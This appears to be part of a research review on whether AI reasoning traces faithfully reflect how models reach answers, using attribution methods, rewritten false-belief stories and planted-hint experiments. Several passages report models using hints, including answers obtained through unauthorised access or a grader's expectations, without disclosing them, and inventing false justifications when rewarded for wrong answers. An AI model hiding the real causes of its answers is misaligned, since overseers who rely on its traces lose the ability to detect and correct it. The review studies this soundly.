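One extra round of attribution follows paths from the story to the trace to the answer. It misses longer paths, such as one from a story sentence to an early remark, then to a later remark, and then to the answer. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tracing the Evidence* that this loses important evidence. In their example, the question depends on an officer's cap in a photograph divided into 176 patches. Direct scores ranked the cap 164th. Following the single strongest path raised it to 51st, and adding up all paths raised it to 2nd. The sum ranked it higher because many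 weak paths ran through words such as "wearing" and "badge".

VTRACE computes the sum over all paths in one step, much as Walker and Ewetz do, but adjusts each path's weight according to its length. Leaving out indirect paths worsened the average deletion score from 0.187 to 0.273.

The argument is plausible, but it doesn't show how much FlashTrace loses. FlashTrace weights all the tokens of the trace rather than following only the strongest path, and the comparison with no indirect paths doesn't cover the case of one extra round. Pan and colleagues compared FlashTrace with an exhaustive token-by-token version on MorehopQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The exhaustive version scored 0.116 and FlashTrace 0.128, so FlashTrace lost little by taking the shortcut there. All of VTRACE's tests used images, where the evidence may be more scattered than in a short story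 with two decisive sentences.

### DeltaTrace

*DELTATRACE* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that starts from a measured total and divides it into scores, whereas the methods so far build up a total from small pieces. The model processes the same response twice, once after the real text and once after a version in which end-of-text tokens replace every token to be explained. The scores must add up to $\Delta F$, the difference in the response's log-probability between the two runs.

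DeltaTrace divides $\Delta F$ by going backwards through the model's operations. It uses the slope of the straight line between an operation's values in the masked and real runs. Ordinary gradients use the slope at the real input, which is inaccurate for large changes. For example, if an operation squares its input and the input goes from 1 in the masked run to 3 in the real one, the output goes from 1 to 9, a change of 8. The line's slope is (9 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 4, which gives exactly 8 when multiplied by the input change of 2. The slope at 3 is 6, which would predict a change of 12. When two inputs of a multiplication change together, as attention weights and value vectors do, DeltaTrace splits their joint effect equally between them.

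A token's score can be negative, which means that the token made the response less probable. This would be useful if, for example, the onion story also mentioned a window through which Sophie could see into the room. A negative score could show that this sentence made "Sophie did not see the move" less probable.

The scores add up to a real difference, but each score isn't necessarily right, because there are many ways to divide the same total. The equal split is a convention, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge when they say the slopes depend on the chosen allocation rules.

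On the examples that Pan and colleagues released, DeltaTrace had the best deletion score on 10 of 13 tasks. Its largest improvement over FlashTrace was on MATH, where the score fell from 0.349 to 0.232. It also recovered more planted evidence on all six needle tasks, by 6 to 24 percentage points. No method did well on questions that required eight items at once; DeltaTrace recovered 14% and FlashTrace 8%.

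The deletion test somewhat favours DeltaTrace. It masks text with end-of-text tokens and measures the drop from the full text to the fully masked text, and DeltaTrace uses the same tokens and endpoints to define its scores.

Liang and colleagues also reran the older methods, and their results on variable tracking are very different from those of Pan and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of relevant tokens in the top 10% for the two tasks on which both groups used that cut-off. AttnLRP is the method Pan and colleagues used to show that traces absorb credit.

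| Method | Two links, Pan and colleagues | Two links, Liang and colleagues | Four links, Pan and colleagues | Four links, Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFR | 13.6 | 81.2 | 25.3 | 70.1 |
| AttnLRP | 21.2 | 83.4 | 22.9 | 70.5 |
| FlashTrace | 69.8 | 72.4 | 75.5 | 68.3 |
| DeltaTrace | | 93.8 | | 71.3 |

FlashTrace's large lead over the older methods disappears in the rerun. Liang and colleagues explained only the answer tokens, ranked only tokens in the passage itself and gave FlashTrace three extra rounds. It isn't clear which of these differences matters most. Because a method's recall can go from 14% to 81% on the same task, it would be unwise to choose a method for stories based on its recall in one paper.

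### Scoring the sentences of a trace

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) ask which sentences of a trace matter for the rest of it. For their main measure, they have the model continue the trace 100 times from just before each sentence and 100 times from just after it. From the first set, they discard continuations that begin with a sentence of similar meaning, since these don't show what happens without the original. They then compare the two distributions of final answers using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

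If 98% of the continuations ended in "yes" with the sentence "Sophie did not see the move", but only 60% did when a different sentence replaced it, the divergence would be about 0.9. If the model soon wrote an equivalent sentence anyway and still answered "yes", the divergence would be near 0. The original sentence would then be replaceable at that point, though the answer might still depend on the thought it expresses.

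This distinction changes which sentences appear important. When Bogdan and colleagues interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately, calculations shifted the answer most. When they let it continue, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt had more effect, presumably because the plan determines which calculations follow.

They compared resampling with two measures based on attention. The first uses what they call receiver heads, which are attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. The attention a sentence got from the 16 most concentrated heads had a correlation of only 0.22 with its effect under resampling. For the second measure, they blocked all attention to a sentence, in every layer and head, and recorded how much the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. This measure had a correlation of 0.20 with resampling, or 0.34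 for sentences fewer than five apart.

Bogdan and colleagues reasonably consider these correlations substantial, because resampling is noisy and the measures capture partly different kinds of influence. But correlations this low also mean that the measures will often disagree about which sentence matters. The main results come from one 14-billion-parameter model and 20 traces on ten maths problems. Resampling also takes a lot of compute, since the average trace had 144 sentences and covering all of them requires roughly 14,400 continuations.

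Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, propose a cheaper method, AttriCoT. It divides the prompt and the response into units, such as sentences, and describes the log-probability of each response unit $y_t$ with a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each part depends on earlier ones:

$$\log P(y_t) \approx \gamma_t + \sum_{s} \alpha_{s,t}\,\mathbb{I}(x_s) + \sum_{\tau < t} \beta_{\tau,t}\,\mathbb{I}(y_\tau)$$

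The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if a unit is present and 0 if it has been removed. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the scores of the prompt units and the earlier response units, respectively, and $\gamma_t$ is a constant. In its standard form, AttriCoT removes one unit at a time, measures the average log-probability per token of every later unit, and fits the coefficients by linear regression.

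If we remove one unit at a time and fit the causal model without a penalty on large coefficients, each coefficient is the drop in log-probability when that unit is missing. The model then only repeats the masking calculation from the onion table for every pair of units. This takes less computation than resampling because one pass scores all later units, so the number of passes grows in proportion to the number of units. An onion story with four prompt sentences, four reasoning sentences and an answer needs nine passes, plus one for the original, whereas resampling the four reasoning sentences takes hundreds of continuations.

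Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four reasoning models and five datasets covering mathematics, science, general knowledge and logic puzzles. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, it did up to 15–30% better on a perturbation test than the attention-blocking measure from *Thought Anchors*, depending on the model. AttriCoT also measures dependence on the prompt, so one run on a theory-of-mind story would show how strongly the answer and each reasoning sentence depend on each sentence of the story.

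### What a good test result leaves open

Replacing many of a story's words with end-of-text tokens produces an input unlike almost anything in a model's training data. If "yes" then becomes less probable, the cause may be the missing information or the odd input. A good deletion score can't separate these explanations, because the deletion test makes the same kind of change. Some methods use more natural replacements. ReAGent, one of the methods that Walker and Ewetz compare, fills the gap with another language model's predictions, but the new words may add facts that weren't in the story.

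Any method that removes one unit at a time can underestimate redundant cues. Suppose the onion story includes a sentence about Sophie leaving and a later one about Frank being alone when he moved the onion. If only one is masked, the other still shows that she was away, so both may score close to zero even if the model relies on them completely. One variant of AttriCoT also removes random pairs of units, using as many pairs as there are units. With nine units, a particular pair has about a one-in-four chance of being included, but with 150 units the chance is only about 1%. DeltaTrace masks everything together, so the total it measures includes the joint effect, but each sentence's share depends on the rules for dividing that total.

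A trace repeats facts from the story, so the model may have two sources for the same fact. The small score for Sophie's leaving in the answer column may mean that the model takes this fact only from its trace, or that it can use either source and still has the trace when the story sentence is masked. Masking the story sentence and the trace step together would help distinguish these explanations. If "yes" falls much further than when the step alone is masked, the model was also able to use the story directly.

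A deeper problem with keeping the response fixed is that the scores can't show whether the model would have reached the same answer without a cue, however well they do on deletion tests. In the worked example, tracing credit through the step gave Frank's move 35% of the credit for the answer. But the right answer is "yes" even without the move, and a model that starts again from the shortened story will probably give it. The move therefore explains why the model wrote *this* trace, but probably has no effect on the answer it would have reached.

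Those tests also usually measure the probability of the whole response, which is mostly the trace. A method that correctly identifies what produced a hundred words of reasoning could be wrong about what produced the one-word answer "yes" and still score nearly as well. The grounding claim requires separate tests for the reasoning and the answer.

### Attribution on false-belief stories

*The Alignment Formula* (Zgreabăn, 2024), a master's thesis at Utrecht University, compared attribution scores with human reading times on newly written false-belief stories. The experiment recorded how long each of 79 participants, after exclusions, spent on each word. A gradient method scored how much each word contributed to the answers of small question-answering models, which did not produce reasoning traces.

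For each story, Zgreabăn took the ten words people read most slowly and the ten with the highest attribution scores, and compared their ranks. A word on the human list but not the model's counted as a difference of 11. Many of the differences were 11, so most of the words on the human lists weren't on the models' lists. The rankings were more similar for content words than for function words such as pronouns. Further training on questions with particular pronouns or with clauses such as "thinks that" didn't make the rankings more similar.

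People answered about 70% of the questions correctly and the models at most about 50%, so unsurprisingly the two differed. A close match would have been weak evidence of plausibility, since people may slow down at a word just because it is long or unexpected, and it would not have been evidence of faithfulness.

The evaluations of FlashTrace, DeltaTrace, *Thought Anchors* and AttriCoT described above don't include false-belief stories or questions about attitudes. Applying AttriCoT to the stories that Zhong and colleagues used would take fairly little compute, since it needs only the model's log-probabilities. If Thinking-RFT trains the model to ground its reasoning in the story, masking the sentence about Matthew's love of bananas should lower the probability of the matching reasoning step, and masking that step should lower the probability of the answer "negative". Both drops should be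 larger than in the untrained model. However, the trained model may assign higher probability to everything it writes, so the drops from masking irrelevant sentences about Grant would be needed as a baseline.

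## Changing the input

Masking a sentence measures how much an existing response depends on it. Testing whether the model would have answered differently requires changing the story and generating a new response. One kind of edit reverses a cue that should decide the answer, so the answer should change too. Another kind adds a cue that should be irrelevant. If the answer changes anyway, one can check whether the trace mentions the added cue.

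### Rewriting the decisive words

Zhong and colleagues used GPT-5 to find the words that determine the right answer in OpenToM and ToMATO stories, change them so that a different answer became right, and validate the result. In their example, "like" becomes "dislike". The table gives percentage accuracy on the original and rewritten stories.

| Model | OpenToM, original | OpenToM, rewritten | ToMATO, original | ToMATO, rewritten |
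|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.0 | 46.0 | 69.0 | 68.0 |
| SFT | 83.1 | 66.0 | 87.9 | 73.8 |
| Thinking-RFT | 89.1 | 81.2 | 90.0 | 85.3 |

A model that ignored the rewritten words would repeat its original answer, so it could be right about a rewritten story only if it had been wrong about the original. The Thinking-RFT model got 10.9% of the OpenToM originals wrong, and would have scored at most 10.9% on the rewrites if it had ignored the changes. It scored 81.2%, so its answers depend heavily on the words that GPT-5 changed. The same is true of the SFT model, which scored 66.0% but would have scored at most 16.9% if it had ignored those words.

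These accuracies don't show how often a model that was right about the original was also right about the rewrite, but they do limit it. Suppose there are 100 pairs of stories, and the model gets 89 originals and 81 rewrites right. In the worst case, it gets the rewrite right in all 11 pairs where it got the original wrong. That leaves 70 correct rewrites among the other 89 pairs, or 79%. In the best case, all 81 correct rewrites are among those 89 pairs, which makes 91%. If $a$ is the accuracy on the originals and $c$ the accuracy on the rewrites, then

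$$\frac{a + c - 1}{a} \;\leq\; P(\text{rewrite right} \mid \text{original right}) \;\leq\; \frac{\min(a, c)}{a}$$

with 0 as the lower limit if the left side is negative. Zhong and colleagues report the left side, which they call a lower bound on conditional flip consistency, and treat a higher value as a sign of greater sensitivity to the cue. But a lower bound isn't an estimate, and the upper bound matters just as much for comparing models. The next table gives both, along with the corresponding limits for the share of all pairs in which the model gets both versions right.

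| Model | Rewrite right if original right, OpenToM | Rewrite right if original right, ToMATO | Both right, OpenToM | Both right, ToMATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0–1.00 | 0.54–0.99 | 0–0.45 | 0.37–0.68 |
| SFT | 0.59–0.79 | 0.70–0.84 | 0.49–0.66 | 0.62–0.74 |
| Thinking-RFT | 0.79–0.91 | 0.84–0.95 | 0.70–0.81 | 0.75–0.85 |

In the first two columns, the ranges for SFT and Thinking-RFT overlap by less than half a percentage point. SFT could match Thinking-RFT only if SFT were near the top of its range and Thinking-RFT were near the bottom of its own. Thinking-RFT is therefore very probably more consistent, but only results for individual pairs could confirm this. In the last two columns, the ranges don't overlap, so Thinking-RFT gets both versions right more often than SFT however the errors are distributed across pairs.

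The comparison with the untrained model is less clear. Its conditional consistency could be anywhere from 0 to 1 on OpenToM, and could be higher than the Thinking-RFT model's on ToMATO. Zhong and colleagues treat a small drop in accuracy as evidence of robustness, but by that standard the untrained model is the most robust of the three, since its accuracy hardly changes. The best evidence that training helped comes from OpenToM, where the Thinking-RFT model gets both versions right in at least 70% of pairs and the untrained model does so in at most 45%.

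All these limits assume that both accuracies were measured on the same questions. The two trained models' original accuracies match their scores on the full test sets, but the untrained model's differ slightly (45.0% instead of 46.4% on OpenToM, and 69.0% instead of 67.5% on ToMATO). If GPT-5 rewrote only some of the test questions, the formula may combine scores from different sets, and the limits would then be approximate.

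Some rewrites also left the right answer unclear. For example, if Matthew hates bananas and Grant takes one away, Matthew may be pleased or may not care, and the question offers both "positive" and "neutral" as answers. Zhong and colleagues inspected the Thinking-RFT model's remaining errors and attribute most of them to this kind of ambiguity. They say removing the ambiguous pairs reduced the model's loss of accuracy, but they don't give the new figure or say whether they removed the same pairs for the SFT model.

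Zhong and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning "grounds reasoning in causal factors", but they scored only the answers in this test. The SFT model writes no reasoning, yet its answers follow the rewritten cue most of the time, so a model doesn't need a trace to pass. They also left out No-Thinking-RFT, the comparison that could show whether writing a trace makes answers follow the cue more reliably. They could have checked the traces that the Thinking-RFT model wrote for each pair. If a trace still includes the claim that Matthew loves bananas after the story has changed to "hates", but the answer is correct, the model didn't get its answer from that sentence.

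### Altered false-belief stories

Psychologists were altering stories to expose crude strategies before reasoning models became common. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) started from stories that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had answered correctly. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", can't see inside and reads the label. Given the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of", GPT-3.5 assigned "chocolate" a 99% probability as the next word. The probability was still 95% when Ullman made the bag transparent, 98% when he specified that Sam can't read, and 87% when Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself.

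Another story follows the pattern of the Sally-Anne experiment. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, then Mark moves it to a box and leaves too. When Ullman asked where Mark thinks the cat is, GPT-3.5 gave the basket a 99% probability, even though Mark had moved the cat himself. The model seems to have learned that someone in such a story looks in the wrong place, without keeping track of who.

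An extra space in the prompt could change the answer. In an early version of his paper, Ullman reported that GPT-3.5 also got wrong which snack Sam loves to eat when the bag was transparent. He later traced this result to an accidental double space in the prompt. The model favoured popcorn at 58% with a single space and chocolate at 53% with a double space.

Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right but fails completely on 213 × 261, we should conclude that it hasn't learned to multiply, not that it is 99% successful. Likewise, the 81.2% on rewritten OpenToM stories doesn't show whether the errors are scattered or concentrated in one kind of rewrite.

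Several of Ullman's alterations reappear in the stories by Nickel and colleagues, on which the models of 2023 and 2024 often failed. Later reasoning models do better on most of these alterations. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote a new story for each of seven alterations, because the published stories may have been in training data. Each story had two separately scored questions. De Haan and colleagues tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok-3-mini, and Claude with its thinking mode on and off. A model earned a full point for a right answer with sound reasoning and half a point for coming close, which included correcting a wrong answer when asked to explain it. In the table, the scores from de Haan and colleagues are averages between 0 and 1.

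| Alteration | GPT-3.5's probability for the wrong answer (Ullman) | Claude, thinking off | Claude, thinking on | The other three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent container with a false label | 95% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| The character can't read the label | 98% | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| A trusted friend reveals the contents | 97% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| The character wrote the false label | 87% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
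| The object moves between transparent containers | 94% | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| The object is on the containers, not in them | 97% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Someone tells the character about the move | 97% | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Turning on thinking raised Claude's total from 7 to 10 points out of 14. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding solutions they were already capable of finding, and doubt that it gives them a new form of theory of mind. Seven stories with two questions each are too few to measure the improvement precisely, but the study does compare the same model with and without thinking, which the counterfactual test by Zhong and colleagues did not do.

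The failures are more informative for the grounding claim, because they show that a trace can name every state change and still get the belief wrong. In one story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, Lin moves it onto a suitcase, and Adu comes back. Claude's summary of its reasoning lists each event correctly, calls the story a "classic false belief task", and concludes that Adu will look for the flower on the chest. The summary doesn't mention that a flower on a suitcase is in plain view.

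De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models fail because they can't picture the scene. A simpler explanation is that Claude recognised a familiar plot and gave its usual answer. Benchmark scores that they reprint from another study fit this explanation better. The benchmark, a paraphrased version of ToMi, has separate scores for characters who missed the move (false beliefs) and characters who know about it (true beliefs). As OpenAI's o3-mini went from low to high reasoning effort, its accuracy on false beliefs rose from 62.5% to 99.5%, while its accuracy on true beliefs fell from 65.5% to 28.5%. The average stayed at 64%. More reasoning seems to have made the model answer more often as if the character had missed the move, without helping it tell the two cases apart. The larger o1 model had a similar imbalance, but more effort reduced it by raising accuracy on true beliefs from 37% to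 49%, while accuracy on false beliefs stayed at 96–98.5%.

This suggests that some counterfactual rewrites should take away a character's knowledge, for example by having Sophie leave before the move instead of watching it, and others should give it back. A model that always assumes a false belief would do well on the first kind and badly on the second. A single accuracy figure for all rewrites, like the one for OpenToM, hides this difference.

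### Planted hints

Editing the decisive words can't reveal a cue that influences the answer when it shouldn't. To find such influences, researchers add a misleading cue of their own. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces the method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. Models' answers shifted towards these suggestions, but their traces didn't mention them. Most later studies follow the same steps:

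1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is C".
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the trace mentions the hint or presents it as a reason.

The result is the share of kept cases that pass the last step. The studies usually call this share "faithfulness", but "disclosure rate" is more exact, because the share covers only one part of causal faithfulness: whether the trace discloses a cause that mattered.

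The most cited figures come from Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), which tested DeepSeek-R1 and the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude mentioned the hints it had used in 25% of cases and R1 in 39%. For more troubling hints, such as an answer obtained through unauthorised access to a system, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a preference for brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

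Anthropic also tested whether reinforcement learning on correct answers increases disclosure. This bears directly on the grounding claim because Zhong and colleagues used a similar reward. Anthropic trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard mathematics and programming problems, expecting a model that needed its trace more to disclose more in it. The disclosure rate rose at first, by a relative 63% on one evaluation and 41% on another, but levelled off at 28% and 20% respectively, even with much more training.

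In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded Claude for choosing the wrong answers that the hints pointed to. It learned to choose them in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

These rates can't be applied directly to the Thinking-RFT model. Anthropic notes that its multiple-choice questions weren't hard enough to require a trace, and that the traces that omitted a hint seldom helped the model reach its answer. On OpenToM, training with a trace improved accuracy by about ten points over the same training without one, so the Thinking-RFT model may depend more on its trace. Anthropic's experiments do show that rewarding correct answers isn't enough to make a model disclose what it used.

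### Mentioning a hint and giving it as a reason

Young repeated the test with 12 open models on 498 questions about general knowledge and graduate-level science. For each question, all six hints pointed to the same wrong option. Five of the hints were written messages, and models switched to the option these suggested in 10,276 cases.

Young then applied two tests to the traces. The first began with a keyword search for phrases such as "professor believes" and sent the traces without a match to a panel of three language models. The second used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the trace relied on the hint to reach its answer or merely mentioned it. The table shows the percentage of traces that passed each test.

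| Hint | Cases | Keywords, then panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6 | 35.5 |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 97.3 | 53.9 |
| Metadata in the prompt gives it as the answer | 1,531 | 60.4 | 69.9 |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 80.6 | 77.7 |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 88.4 | 79.4 |
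| All | 10,276 | 82.6 | 69.7 |

The professor hint has the highest disclosure rate by the first method but the second-lowest by the second method. Nearly every trace refers to the professor, but in almost half of them Claude Sonnet 4 didn't find that the reasoning relied on the professor's opinion. A trace might note that the professor favours C and then argue for C on other grounds. That counts as disclosure if a mention is enough, but not if the trace must give the professor's opinion as a reason, which is what the grounding claim requires.

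Some models' rankings change considerably between the two methods, although Young describes the relative rankings as stable. Qwen3.5-27B rises from seventh with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge to first with the keyword method, while OLMo-3.1-32B falls from third to ninth. DeepSeek-R1 scores 74.8% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young attributes this difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader criterion for disclosure. A model's disclosure rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which hints and judge were used.

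The third step also has a weakness, because an answer can move to the hinted option by chance. Young's sixth hint helps estimate how often this happens. It only reordered the options so that the target came first, which gives a model almost no reason to choose it. The answer still moved to the target in 186 of 5,976 runs, or about 3%. Suppose that 186 of the 650 switches after the "earlier conversation" hint were also accidental, and that none of those traces relied on the hint. The disclosure rate for the remaining 464 would be about 50% instead of 35.5%. This correction is rough, but it shows that the hints with the weakest influence will tend to look the least disclosed. Asking the unhinted question several times would give a better estimate of accidental switches.

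Young also reports that a keyword search found references to the hints in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. A final answer is usually a short statement of the result and leaves out most of what the trace contains, even when nothing is being suppressed, so this gap does not establish Young's interpretation that models suppress what they know.

Planted hints are artificial, since real questions rarely come with a note about the grader. But Young reports that Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found that traces are often unfaithful in natural settings too. They also distinguish whether a trace discloses a planted hint from the broader question of whether its reasoning is faithful.

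### Preferences that the model has to infer

Some cues take a little theory of mind to notice. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues ...*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models questions on which people disagree, such as one about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with evidence of what the user thinks. The evidence is either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails and chat messages, that the model has to infer them from. It appears either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, as if the model had looked it up.

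To count as disclosure here, a trace has to record a decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference. Gema and colleagues combine this with the share of answers that follow the preference. If $f$ is that share and $v$ is the share of those answers whose traces record the decision, then

$$\text{unverbalised adoption} = f\,(1 - v)$$

For example, if half of the answers follow the preference and 60% of those answers have traces that record the decision, 20% of all answers follow the preference without a record of the decision. The product is useful because a low $v$ means little when the answers rarely follow the cue. Two OLMo models, for instance, seldom recorded a decision after a tool call, but they also seldom followed the preference.

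All 15 models recorded the decision in their traces less often when the evidence came from a tool than when the identical text was in the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Every model also disclosed the decision less often when it had to infer the user's preference from raw material than when it read a summary. Difficulty in reading the raw material explains at most part of this gap. When Gema and colleagues asked 11 of the models to identify the preference from the material alone, each was right more than 80% of the time. There was also still a gap of 13 to 14 points between summaries and raw material that the models had rated as equally clear.

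Instructing models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source didn't reliably help. It narrowed the gap in unverbalised adoption between tool results and user messages for seven models and widened it for four. For the three Qwen models, the gap narrowed mostly because unverbalised adoption rose when the evidence was in the user's message.

An answer can also agree with the user for reasons unrelated to the cue. Each preference in the study has two opposing sides, and across the four conditions between 43% and 58% of answers matched the user's side. Gema and colleagues excluded cases in which the model took a firm position without the cue. Even so, a model that picks a side at random will often pick the user's, and a trace that doesn't mention tailoring will then be accurate. Every scenario comes with both preferences, so a stricter test would count how often the answer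 changes sides when the preference does. Zhong and colleagues used the same reversal on their stories.

### Whether a trace has to list every influence

Planted-hint studies count it as a failure when a trace omits the hint. One can object that no explanation lists everything that influenced a decision. Barez and colleagues, for instance, ask only that a trace get the causally important parts right. Young cites Zaman and Srivastava, who argue that a trace can be faithful without naming the hint.

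The design answers part of this objection. It keeps only cases in which the answer changed to the hinted option, so apart from accidental switches, the hint decided the outcome. Anthropic also found that models rewarded for following hints often left out the hint and made up a justification for the wrong answer. In its example, a medical question asks which of four things increases cancer risk, and the right answer is obesity. After a hint that points to fish, the model writes a long argument that fish increases cancer risk and never mentions the hint.

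But the made-up argument may still have produced the answer. The hint might cause the model to look for evidence against fish, and the resulting argument might then lead it to choose fish. In that case the hint would affect the answer through the trace, even though the trace doesn't mention the hint. Or the hint might determine the answer directly, and the argument would make no difference. Both cases can produce the same text and the same disclosure rate, but the answer depends on the reasoning only in the first.

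How serious the omission is also depends on what a reader wants from the trace. The argument about fish is enough to predict the answer, but a reader who wants to know whether the model would say the same without the hint will be misled in both cases. Gema and colleagues tested something close to this second use. They had GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, score how far each answer had been tailored to a preference, and measured how often it scored a case of preference-following above a case without it. Guessing would achieve 0.50, and GPT-5.6-Luna achieved 0.71 to 0.73 with the trace. Compared with seeing only the context and the answer, the trace added 0.01 to 0.02 when the cue was in the user's message and made no detectable difference when it came from a tool. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained slightly more from the traces, but always less than 0.03.

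The grounding claim falls under the second use. Zhong and colleagues want to explain why their model answers correctly, and an explanation that omits a decisive cue would get the reason wrong even if every statement in it were true.

### Using both tests on one story

Rewriting a decisive word can expose a cue that the trace mentions but the model doesn't use to reach its answer. If the trace cites Matthew's love of bananas, but the answer remains "negative" after the story is changed to say he hates them, the stated reason probably didn't produce the answer. Planted hints expose the opposite mismatch, where the model uses a cue that the trace doesn't mention. A model can pass either test and fail the other. For example, it might respond correctly to every change in Matthew's preference but also be swayed by Grant's personality, which its trace never mentions.

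OpenToM would allow both tests without artificial hints, because its stories already contain an irrelevant cue, the mover's personality. One could change Grant from considerate to inconsiderate without changing Matthew's preference or the removal of the banana. The right answer would stay the same. If the model's answer changed, one could check whether the trace gives Grant's character as a reason. The planted-hint studies by Anthropic, Young, and Gema and colleagues used no false-belief stories, so we don't know how often theory-of-mind traces leave out such a cue.

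A model that passes both tests may still draw on the story separately for its trace and its answer. Researchers can test this only by keeping the story fixed and changing the trace.

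## Changing the reasoning

If a model takes its answer from its trace, the answer should change when the trace changes and the story doesn't. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) introduced several ways of testing this, and many later designs are variations on them. The table shows how the main tests apply to the onion story when the model's trace has three steps: Sophie left, she didn't see the move, and she therefore still thinks the onion is in the box.

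| Change | Example | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the trace short | Stop after "Sophie left" and ask for the answer | The model needed something in the rest | The rest was unnecessary |
| Insert an error | Write that she watched the move | A written claim can override the story | The model ignored or corrected the claim |
| Paraphrase | Reword every sentence but keep the meaning | The answer depended on the wording | The meaning may matter, or the whole trace may not |
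| Remove a step | Delete "she didn't see the move" | The model needed that sentence | Another sentence, or the story, was enough |
| Give the trace to another model | Add it to that model's prompt | The text contains something that model can use | The text makes no difference to that model |

If the answer stays the same after the reasoning is changed, the result is hard to interpret because the model can still read the story. In a paraphrase test, unlike the others, the hoped-for result is an unchanged answer. A model that ignores its trace will also produce that result, so a paraphrase test is only useful alongside one of the other tests.

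### Giving the trace to the untrained model

Zhong and colleagues used the last test in the table. They removed the final answer from traces written by their Thinking-RFT model and gave each trace to the untrained model along with the original question. The table shows percentage accuracy.

| | OpenToM | ToMATO |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 46.4 | 67.5 |
| Untrained model with the trained model's trace | 74.7 | 82.0 |
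| Thinking-RFT model | 89.1 | 90.0 |

The traces gave the untrained model about two thirds of the improvement that training had produced (28.3 of 42.7 points on OpenToM and 14.5 of 22.5 on ToMATO). The traces therefore contain usable information, which counts against the possibility that the trained model writes only vague remarks in them and does all the useful reasoning outside them.

But the information may simply be the answer, since the reasoning can state the conclusion even when the answer field is removed. Zhong and colleagues print one trace, from a model trained on data with shortcuts, whose reasoning ends by naming the container that Jack supposedly has in mind. A second model only has to copy such a sentence. The test would then show only that the trained model usually reaches the right conclusion, which we already know from its accuracy.

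But copying is probably only part of the explanation. If every trace stated its conclusion and the untrained model always copied it, that model would score about as high as the trained one. It scored 14.4 points lower on OpenToM and 8.0 points lower on ToMATO. Either many of the traces leave part of the answer to be inferred, or the untrained model often doesn't use what is in the trace. Deleting every sentence that states the answer and repeating the test would help distinguish these explanations.

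Even a perfect score wouldn't show how the first model produced its answer. A student who looks up an answer in the back of the book may still write out a solution that helps a classmate. Similarly, the Thinking-RFT model could work out directly from the story that Sophie thinks the onion is in the box, and separately write a trace that lets another model reach the same answer.

The reverse transplant, in which the trained model reads the untrained model's traces, would reveal more about the trained model. If its accuracy on OpenToM fell from 89% towards 46%, its answers would clearly depend on the traces' content. If its accuracy stayed near 89%, it could evidently answer without a good trace. Zhong and colleagues' experiment is also the only one in this section that used social stories. The others used mathematics, logic, general knowledge, programming and similar tasks.

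### Where the answer settles

Cutting a trace after every sentence shows how the answer develops. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, did this with three open models on competition mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. After each sentence they closed the reasoning, made the model answer at once, and recorded its confidence $p_i$, the probability it gave to its most likely next token. They define the commitment boundary as the sentence after which confidence rises most:

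$$i^* = \operatorname{argmax}_i\ (p_i - p_{i-1})$$

For example, a model's confidence might be 0.55 after it writes that the onion was in a box, 0.60 after it writes that Sophie left, 0.97 after it writes "she didn't see the move", and still 0.97 after it rechecks the order of events, so the boundary is the third sentence.

With OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the largest rise in the answer's probability was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so most of the increase came from one sentence. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports a similar pattern on questions about patients. The answer's probability rose steadily when averaged over many traces, but in individual traces it mostly rose in jumps.

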